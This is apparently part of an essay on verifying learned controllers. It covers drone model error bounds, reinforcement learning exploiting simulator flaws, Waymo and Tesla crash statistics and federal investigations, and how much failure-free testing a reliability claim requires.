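Wind, a worn propeller or a draining battery changes the drone's dynamics after training, so some systems keep estimating them in flight. Rapid motor adaptation, a method first developed for walking robots, uses a second network to infer these changes from recent states and commands while the controller's weights stay fixed. SkyDreamer's running estimate of its motor limit serves a similar purpose. Other systems update the model itself. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a network uses the drone's state and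 command to predict the difference between the measured acceleration and the physics model's prediction. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes a network that learns during flight from its one-step prediction errors. It compares predicted and measured states because measured accelerations are often too noisy to learn from. Both approaches reduce the need for an accurate model in advance, but they make verification harder because a proof about the original model does not cover the updated one.

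### How small errors grow

A short calculation relates the one-step error to the error after many steps. Let F be the real closed loop and F̂ the model of it, with the same controller in both. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most ε in one step, at every state the real machine visits:

|F(x) − F̂(x)| ≤ ε.

Suppose also that one step of the modelled loop stretches the distance between any two states a and b by a factor of at most L:

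|F̂(a) − F̂(b)| ≤ L·|a − b|.

Let e(t) be the distance between the real state x(t) and the simulated state x̂(t). After one more step,

e(t+1) = |F(x(t)) − F̂(x̂(t))| ≤ |F(x(t)) − F̂(x(t))| + |F̂(x(t)) − F̂(x̂(t))| ≤ ε + L·e(t).

The first term is the new error that the model makes in this step, and the second is the old error after the loop has stretched or shrunk it. If both start from the same state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up the series for T steps gives

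e(T) ≤ ε·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or Tε when L is exactly 1.

With an error of 1 millimetre per step (ε = 0.001) and 100 steps, the bound is about 2.6 metres for L = 1.05, 10 cm for L = 1 and 2 cm for L = 0.95. When L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the loop it is used in as well as on its one-step error.

The real error can stay well below the bound if errors in different directions cancel. Busetto and colleagues note that in models that add up many small predicted changes, errors that always point the same way do not cancel. NanoBench's physics model had this kind of error.

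Feedback usually helps because a good controller pulls nearby states together, which makes L smaller. The two drone benchmarks replayed recorded motor commands, which stayed the same when the simulated drone drifted away. Their half-second errors are therefore larger than a training simulator would typically produce with a controller in the loop. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories* uses feedback to reduce the build-up of error by fitting its correction to the drone and controller together. A poor controller can instead raise L above 1.

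### Why training finds the model's errors

So far the controller has been fixed. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it chooses the controller by its score in the model. Write the score that a controller π earns in simulation as

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + δ(π),

where J(π) is the score it would earn on the real machine and δ(π) is the simulator's error. Training looks for the highest Ĵ. It can raise Ĵ by improving real performance or by finding behaviour that the simulator overrates, and it has no means of distinguishing the two.

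The controller with the best simulated score tends to be worse in reality than in simulation, even if the simulator is right on average. If 1,000 controllers are equally good in reality, and the simulator's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the controller with the highest simulated score will look about 3.2 points better than it is, on average. Reinforcement learning tries far more variations and steers towards whatever the simulator rewards, including states that no recording covers. MAVLab's network that overheated motors is an example, because the simulator at first did not penalise violent switching.

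NanoBench shows how a learned model can make a controller look more accurate than it is. Ullah and Baca trained two networks to imitate the drone's standard controller and tested them in a learned model of the drone. Their typical position errors were 0.15 and 0.18 metres, while the standard controller's error on the real drone was 0.29 metres. Ullah and Baca warn against comparing these figures directly, because the learned model is an idealised drone. A direct comparison would make one network seem almost twice as accurate as the controller it copied.

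Ullah and Baca also tested a planner that samples 128 command sequences, uses a learned model to predict the result of each over a tenth of a second, and favours those with the best predicted results. It was more than half a metre off course 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that the planner exploited errors in the model, but say that they had not tuned its settings and draw no general conclusion about planners of this type. The experiment is consistent with exploitation but does not show how much of the failure exploitation caused.

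### When a proof about the model holds for the machine

A verifier does not search for high scores, but it also works with F̂. The cart that halves its distance to the mark at every step (L = 0.5) shows what it takes for a proof to carry over. Starting within 1 metre, it had to get within 0.1 metres in four steps, and in the model it gets within 0.0625. If the model is wrong by at most ε metres per step, the real cart can be farther away by at most

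ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 1.875ε.

The real cart therefore meets the requirement if 0.0625 + 1.875ε ≤ 0.1, so ε must be at most 0.02. A proof about an approximate model can thus hold for the real machine if the model is known to be accurate to 2 cm per step. The model needs this accuracy only within 1 metre of the mark, because a cart that starts there never leaves if the error stays within the bound.

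If the real motor is five times as strong as the modelled one, as in the earlier example of a runaway cart, the model is wrong by 2 metres after one step starting at 1 metre, which is 100 times the allowance.

Verifiers can build the allowance into the proof by adding an unknown disturbance w(t) to each step:

x(t+1) = F̂(x(t)) + w(t), with w(t) in a set W.

A property proved for every such disturbance also holds for the real machine, as long as every real one-step error lies in W. A larger W makes this condition easier to satisfy but the property harder to prove. The velocity error of NanoBench's physics model averaged 0.05 metres per second over each hundredth of a second, so W would have to allow errors larger than that at every step. A proof would then succeed only if the controller were very robust to such errors.

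### Bounding the error where there is no data

A computer can bound L because it is a property of the model, but ε depends on how the real machine behaves, including in states it has never been in. There are no data for those states, so every way of obtaining ε relies on an assumption instead.

One way is to assume that the learned correction is accurate throughout a region. *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) proves that a quadcopter's attitude error shrinks exponentially to a small remainder once the drone enters the region where the network has learned the disturbance. The size of the remainder depends on the network's approximation error. The paper argues that this error can be arbitrarily small because, by the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But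 the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a particular recording will find them.

A bound from data needs a limit on how fast the error can change between recorded points. If the model's error is at most ε₀ at every recorded point, no state in the region is farther than r from a recorded point, and the error changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the error is at most

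ε₀ + K·r

everywhere in the region. *Learning on the Fly* restrains part of K by penalising networks whose output changes sharply with their input, which tends to improve predictions outside the training data. The rest of K depends on the real drone's aerodynamics, and the engineer has to assume a value.

Making r small is also difficult. Velocity, attitude, rotation rate and four motor commands come to 13 numbers. Recording every combination of just ten values of each would take 10¹³ samples, or about 3,000 years of flight at 100 samples per second. NanoBench has 641,915 samples. The full set is unnecessary because real flights use only a small part of these combinations and known physics can be used to fill in much of the rest, but the gaps can still be large. For example, Busetto and colleagues kept the drone's heading fixed in every flight, so their data contains no deliberate turns about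 the vertical axis.

#### Conformance checking

In conformance checking, the engineer computes the error w(t) = x(t+1) − F̂(x(t)) for each recorded step and checks that it lies in W, the set of errors the model allows for. If any error falls outside W, the model does not account for the recording, and the engineer must improve the model or enlarge W. A variant for longer stretches of the recording checks that the recorded path stays inside the sets of states the model predicts.

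Passing the check shows that W was large enough for the recording. Applying that result to the next flight requires assuming that the flight will resemble the recorded ones. Suppose W is just large enough to contain N recorded errors, and the next error comes from the same source, with all orderings by size equally likely. The chance that the new error is the largest, and so falls outside W, is 1/(N + 1). For 1,000 recorded errors, that is about one step in 1,000, or once every ten seconds at 100 steps per second. Engineers can add a margin to W, but they cannot determine from the data how much is enough.

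An error bound derived from recorded flights can also fail completely at a higher speed. Ullah and Baca measured the error of the Crazyflie's onboard position estimate on a knot-shaped path at three speeds. It averaged about 21 mm over 11 flights at 0.5 metres per second and 22 mm over ten flights at 0.75 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it averaged 3.1 metres over seven flights. Anyone who derived a bound from the 21 slower flights would have had good reason to trust it, because those flights gave no sign of the fault. Ullah and Baca think the most plausible cause is that position data sent to the drone by radio arrived late or got lost.

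Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023), in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, estimate the disturbance while the machine operates instead of relying on old recordings. Their method estimates the average disturbance and its spread from a window of recent measurements, then computes the states the machine could reach in the near future. It ran ten times a second on an unmanned boat subject to wind, currents and actuator failures.

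A theorem guarantees that the method's computed sets contain the future states, provided that the current estimates are accurate, the average and the spread change by no more than a known amount per step, and no disturbance exceeds a chosen number of standard deviations. With a limit of three standard deviations, a disturbance that followed a bell curve would exceed that limit about once in 370 steps, or every 37 seconds at ten steps a second. A sudden motor failure can break the assumption of gradual change, unless the engineer has allowed for a jump of that size. The guarantee is weakest at the moment of the change, before new measurements enter the window and the estimate can catch up.

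#### Certified neural dynamics

Another group of methods makes the learned model easier to verify. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues developed a sound method for computing the reachable sets of neural differential equations. If such an equation models the plant and a second network controls the plant, the method can treat the model and controller as one system.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, bring verification into training. They minimise

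prediction error + λ·log(1 + V),

where V adds up the widths of the computed reachable sets along a predicted path and λ sets the weight of this term. The prediction error covers many steps, not just one. On a simulated quadcopter and a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the resulting networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. When large disturbances struck, a planner that used these models and sets succeeded more often than one that used ordinary models and ignored the sets. The hardware test was a demonstration with a robot arm and the block, without measured success rates.

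For the quadcopter's learned dynamics, the computed sets remained tight over a horizon five times as long as the original, with a median volume 1.9 times that found by dense sampling. For a learned controller in continuous time, the ratio was 18.6, excluding runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces cut the share of such runs from 42 to 24 per cent.

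The penalty on V also creates a risk because it favours models that pull nearby states together (those with a small L), whether or not the real machine behaves that way. The prediction error counteracts this only where there is data. If the real loop has L = 1.05 and the learned one has 0.95, the certificate will look tight but be wrong. Shen and Chou tested for this by running sampled starting states through the true dynamics, and the results closely matched the certified sets. This test requires the true dynamics, which are available in a simulator but not for a real drone, where there are only more recordings.

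Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. Their method represents uncertainty, including modelling error, as a box around the starting state, but a model can be wrong at every step. With L = 0.95, an initial error dies away, but a new error of 1 millimetre at each step can build up to 2 cm. They suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error, for example through conformal prediction, which sets the bound from errors on held-out data. Standard conformal prediction assumes that future errors come from the same source as the held-out ones, and a controller can break that assumption by flying the machine differently from how it was flown to collect the data.

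## Road records and investigations: learned driving systems in service

Crash records from public roads do not rely on a model of the car, so model error cannot distort them. They cover the whole system of cameras, software, remote staff and, in many cars, a human driver. They are therefore the most direct measure of harm, but they make it hard to tell which part failed.

### From ALVINN to today's systems

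In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a network that steered a van. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse laser range image, passed them through one hidden layer of 29 units, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at about half a metre per second.

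Engineers at NVIDIA scaled the idea up in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their network had about 250,000 weights and learned to turn camera images into steering commands from 72 hours of human driving. Because recordings of good drivers rarely show a car recovering from the edge of its lane, the team added cameras to the left and right of the central one and labelled their images with the steering that would bring the car back to the middle. They scored the result as

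autonomy = 1 − 6n/T,

where n is the number of times the human took over in T seconds, each takeover counting as six seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, leaving out lane changes and turns between roads, the score was about 98 per cent. That sounds high, but it means one takeover every five minutes.

Current systems use far larger networks and do more than steer. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires the driver to watch the road. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, which reached customers in 2024, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Tesla engineers have since described a network that uses camera video, the car's own motion and navigation data to produce driving commands.

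Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In the design it described in December 2025, learned components combine camera, lidar and radar data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. The system keeps an explicit representation of objects and lanes, and a separate onboard layer checks the proposed path.

Wayve, a British company that supplies software to carmakers, trains a single network to turn sensor data into a driving plan. Nissan has announced that it will sell cars with this software starting in its 2027 financial year. In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a second-generation model, which it says turns images into actions without first describing the scene in words.

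None of the four has published its weights, its training data or a full account of the conventional code that can override the network. The most useful difference for verification is where each system produces a quantity that can be checked. A verifier can compare a path through a map of objects with a rule about distances, but if a network turns pixels directly into commands, the proof has to start from the pixels.

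### Waymo's crash rates

The most detailed road record belongs to Waymo. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file under a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and official traffic estimates for the same areas. The comparison is

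reduction = 1 − (c_W / m_W) / (c_H / m_H),

where c counts vehicles in crashes of a given severity, m counts miles, and W and H stand for Waymo and humans.

A robotaxi company's crash rate is comparable with the national rate for human drivers only if the national rate counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing the company's crashes per mile with national crashes per mile therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

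Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The table breaks down the injury crashes. Its second column gives the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at the benchmark rate.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
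| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary to another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. No controller could eliminate front-to-rear crashes, because some happen when another driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind. A controller can also cause one by braking for no visible reason, but the counts do not separate these two kinds of crash.

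The peer-reviewed basis for these figures is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It reports a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99. An earlier paper from the same group, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo produced both papers, and reviewers at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* assessed the methods. Waymo also publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations.

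#### How far the benchmark can move the result

Chance alone can't explain the difference. In the newest data, Waymo counted about three serious-injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts 58. An exact Poisson interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent if the benchmark is right. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it cannot get the police report in time, but three missing cases would double the count and still leave a reduction of about 90 per cent.

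The benchmark is a larger source of doubt. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent, which would not alter the conclusion.

Location has a stronger effect. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The method does not adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

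The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without automatic emergency braking. This makes it the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis change the number of injuries on the road today, but it does not show whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo has compared its software with such a driver in simulation, but says a crash rate for these drivers cannot be calculated because there is no count of the miles they drive.

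#### Evidence from outside the company's series

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, points out that the mileage figures come from Waymo's own reports. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. An outside analyst can check Waymo's crashes against the federal database but has to rely on the company for the mileage.

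*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which can be calculated without mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share of all crashes also falls. The study covers every company that files federal reports on driverless cars, for 2021 to 2024, and its results point in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The mix can't be used to measure the overall crash rate, though, because it would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

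An older study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers. Automated cars with a human safety driver had about as many as Uber drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re found substantial reductions in liability claims, but it worked with Waymo on the study.

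I find the case for a large reduction convincing for the streets where Waymo operates, but it does not automatically extend to other places. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads a limitation of the data.

### Tesla's published figures

In November 2025, Tesla's safety page listed roughly 5 million miles between major collisions in North America with FSD engaged, compared with roughly 700,000 for the average American driver. This ratio of about seven to one measures something different from Waymo's less favorable ratio for injury crashes.

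A human driver supervises FSD, so a record of its supervised driving cannot show how well the controller would do alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to catch one error in 5,000. The car then has one collision every 5 million miles. Without the driver, the same software would make a dangerous error every 1,000 miles with nobody to correct it. A far better system with a far less attentive driver could have the same supervised collision rate.

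The comparison group is also a problem because the average American car is much older than the average Tesla, and newer cars tend to have fewer crashes thanks to their safety equipment. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may avoid it in heavy snow or at confusing junctions. A fair benchmark would use drivers of similar age and habits, in similar cars, on the same roads and in the same weather.

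In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA about a Reuters investigation of these statistics. He called the analysis behind Tesla's claims "weak and misleading" and warned that it might affect how drivers use FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Whether FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving remains an open question because Tesla has not released the data needed to answer it.

### Tesla and the red lights

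Investigations provide detail that crash rates lack. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD covering about 2.9 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Forty-four of the incidents came from complaints by vehicle owners, and the rest came from company crash reports and the media.

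Most of the errors were of two kinds. In the first, the car entered an intersection on a red light. NHTSA counted 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop, failed to remain stopped or displayed the wrong signal. It also had six reports of cars that entered on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In some cases the car stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. In the second, the car moved into oncoming lanes during a turn, across a double yellow line or past wrong-way signs. NHTSA had 22 reports of this, including two from crashes.

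Several red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the system mishandled the same feature of the layout or signals each time. NHTSA wrote that it understood Tesla had since taken action at that intersection, but did not describe the action or any test of it. Tesla may have retrained the network, edited a map or added a rule, and each of these would affect other intersections with the same features very differently.

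NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had a fair chance to intervene. The driver is legally responsible throughout, but a driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to pull away. In December 2025 the agency followed up with *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which concerns the system's ability to detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings. By then violations had risen to at least 80, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. In March 2026 Electrek still listed the investigation among three open federal inquiries into FSD.

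Another of the three investigations covers glare, dust and other conditions that blind the cameras. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 after nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Transport Topics, the agency is concerned that the system fails to detect when its cameras have degraded and to warn the driver. Tesla had issued an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

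### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains why with unusual precision.

The software had long included a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The feature caused no known trouble of this kind until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo uses learned models for this kind of prediction, but the filing does not identify the changed method as a neural network.

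Both parts could have met their own standards and still produced this failure. The new predictor may well have been more accurate on average, and getting out of a bus's way is usually right. The failure arose when the output of one part fed the other. Similarly, the ACAS Xu networks could pass checks on single outputs and still steer two aircraft toward each other.

#### Discovery and repair

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025. An incident in Atlanta on the same day reached the media, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo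 counted 12 citations and no collisions.

The filing describes the check on the correction only as "successful validation" and does not give the number of simulated or real bus encounters, the range of situations tested or the pass mark. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it called the correction sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

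The school district in Austin had already reported 19 incidents. Five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo told the district about the software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout took 12 days, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software, but that does not explain what happened in January.

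#### The incident of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal accident investigator, described one case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

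Nobody was hurt in the incident. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did or while it waited, and one behind it.

The cause differs from the one in the recall. The software acted on a wrong input, as in MAVLab's accelerometer crashes, but here the input came from a person, the remote assistant. A useful proof would have to allow for the assistant's mistakes, for example by requiring the car to wait whenever its sensors disagree with the assistant's answer.

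#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the software fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

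Even if most of the incidents came after the correction, their rate could have fallen considerably. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and almost a year passed between the replacement and the new inquiry. Even excluding the summer holidays, a constant rate would put around four fifths of the incidents after the correction. But the correction did not end the problem, and Waymo's validation did not reveal this before the company declared the work complete.

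### Later cases

Two recalls in 2026 concerned what Waymo's cars do in places they should not enter. In May the company reported that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the remedy then in place as interim. In the case that the report describes, the sensors had detected the water, so the car needed a different response, not just a better detector.

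The other recall concerned construction zones. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the causes, began installing new software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The restriction protected people before anyone understood the failure, and a company that owns its fleet can impose one overnight. In describing the defect, neither recall report attributes the failure to a particular network.

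In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. No rule states how slowly a car must go to meet that standard. A car can obey the speed limit and still be going too fast past a row of parked cars that hides a child.

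NHTSA is considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis, which have no one in the driver's seat responsible for driving, of speeding in active school zones. The evidence consists of three videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. A network trained on human driving could learn to speed from that data, but nobody has shown that this explains the videos.

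### Would a proof have helped?

The school-bus failure never appeared in Waymo's crash rates because it caused no crash. Video, citations, a school district and Waymo's own monitoring exposed the problem. Similarly, a car that runs a red light at an empty intersection does not affect the injury figures, but the same mistake could injure someone another time.

Software changes also take a long time to show up in crash rates. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At its long-run rate, it has a serious-injury crash about once in 90 million miles, or about every five months. If a new release tripled that rate, the company would still wait almost two months, on average, for the first such crash, and by then it may have installed another release. A series of different releases drove the 271 million miles, so a good average over all of them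 is weaker evidence about the latest one.

Investigators often cannot even establish whether the software was driving. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If the logs confirm that it was, someone still has to determine whether the network failed to detect the cones, detected them but responded wrongly, or handed over to a driver who did not wake.

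Defenders of the road record argue, with good reason, that people want to know whether they are more or less likely to be hurt, and that no theorem about a model can establish that. At Waymo's present pace of about 200 million miles a year, the gap between its injury rate and the benchmark amounts to some 600 fewer injury crashes annually, or nearly 400 without the correction for unreported crashes. If regulators had kept the fleet off the road for a year while mathematicians worked on a proof, those crashes would have happened. On this view, requiring complete proof before deployment could cause more injuries than it prevents.

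I think that answer defeats a demand to prove everything first, but it is much weaker against a demand to prove something. A requirement such as "once stopped for an active school bus, remain stopped until its signals go off" is short. The faulty release violated it in the decision logic, where a formal check might have been practical without any proof about camera images. Waymo has not published enough detail to tell whether the part in question was small enough to verify. But trying would have taken only some engineering time before the August release, and would not have required withdrawing the cars already on the road.

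A road record also cannot justify a new system's first miles, because the system has no record yet. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a structured argument called a safety case, and checks that decision against crash data afterwards. Tesla, Wayve and XPeng cannot use Waymo's record to show that their own networks are safe, and Waymo cannot simply apply it to a snowy city. Someone has to decide whether to go ahead with each of these deployments before there is road data on it.

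## Testing: how many trials are needed, and how failures are searched for

Before a system has a road record, its developer can test it in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads with a safety driver. One premise of the case for verification is that no feasible amount of such testing gives enough confidence. Whether that is true depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### Trials without a failure

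Suppose that every trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is only 5 per cent, an unbroken run of successes would be surprising for a system that fails with probability p, and more surprising for a worse one. A tester who sees such a run can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

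n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To show that a drone crashes on fewer than one flight in 1,000, its developers need about 3,000 flights without a crash. The 95 per cent describes the test, which would pass a system with failure probability p only one time in 20. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

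In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles, all driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Aviation sets a stricter standard. According to *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), engineers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. One catastrophic failure per billion hours, at the strict end of that range, would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour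 mission. With 10,000 copies of such a system running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

| Failure | Benchmark rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported road crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 1 month with 100 cars |
| Reported road injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
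| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years with 1,000 aircraft |

Testing can therefore be enough for ordinary crashes, which a company can measure within months, but not for road deaths or aircraft disasters.

These figures are lower bounds because they assume that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Larger improvements are easier to detect, and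 by the same formula a fleet that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. But running a fleet of that size is already deployment. Waymo has come close to the threshold, with 271 million miles, and it accumulated them by carrying passengers.

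### What a few flights can show

When some trials fail, the same reasoning gives an interval. An exact 95 per cent interval leaves out a success rate if it would produce a result as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5 per cent of the time. MonoRace's fastest network, M16, finished one flight in four. The lowest success rate s compatible with that solves

1 − (1 − s)⁴ = 0.025,

and the highest solves

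(1 − s)⁴ + 4s(1 − s)³ = 0.025.

The interval runs from 0.6 to 81 per cent, so the four flights give almost no information about M16's reliability. M23 finished 38 of 43 flights, and its interval runs from about 75 to 96 per cent. Even if M23 had finished all 43, its true crash rate could still have been one in 15.

M17 finished two of four flights before the team repaired its state estimator and all three flights afterwards. Such counts are weak evidence that the repair worked, because if it had made no difference, both crashes would still have fallen among the first four flights 29 per cent of the time. Bahnam and colleagues got better evidence by testing the suspected cause directly. They ran the sensor recordings from the crashes through the new estimator, and it correctly tracked the drone on its way into the gate.

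### Which trials count

The formula assumes that p is the same in every trial and in later use. Retraining breaks this assumption because it can change every weight in the network. MAVLab made M22 by retraining M23, so M23's 43 flights do not count as trials of M22.

Conventional software has a similar problem, because a corrected program is a new program. Engineers have tried to get around this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failure rates of earlier versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their aviation standard after 23 corrections, but the 23rd error would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

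Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a network. Training it on one failure can alter its commands in unrelated states, whereas correcting a line of code may leave the rest of the program unchanged. An update can also worsen performance, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed for software on scientific grounds.

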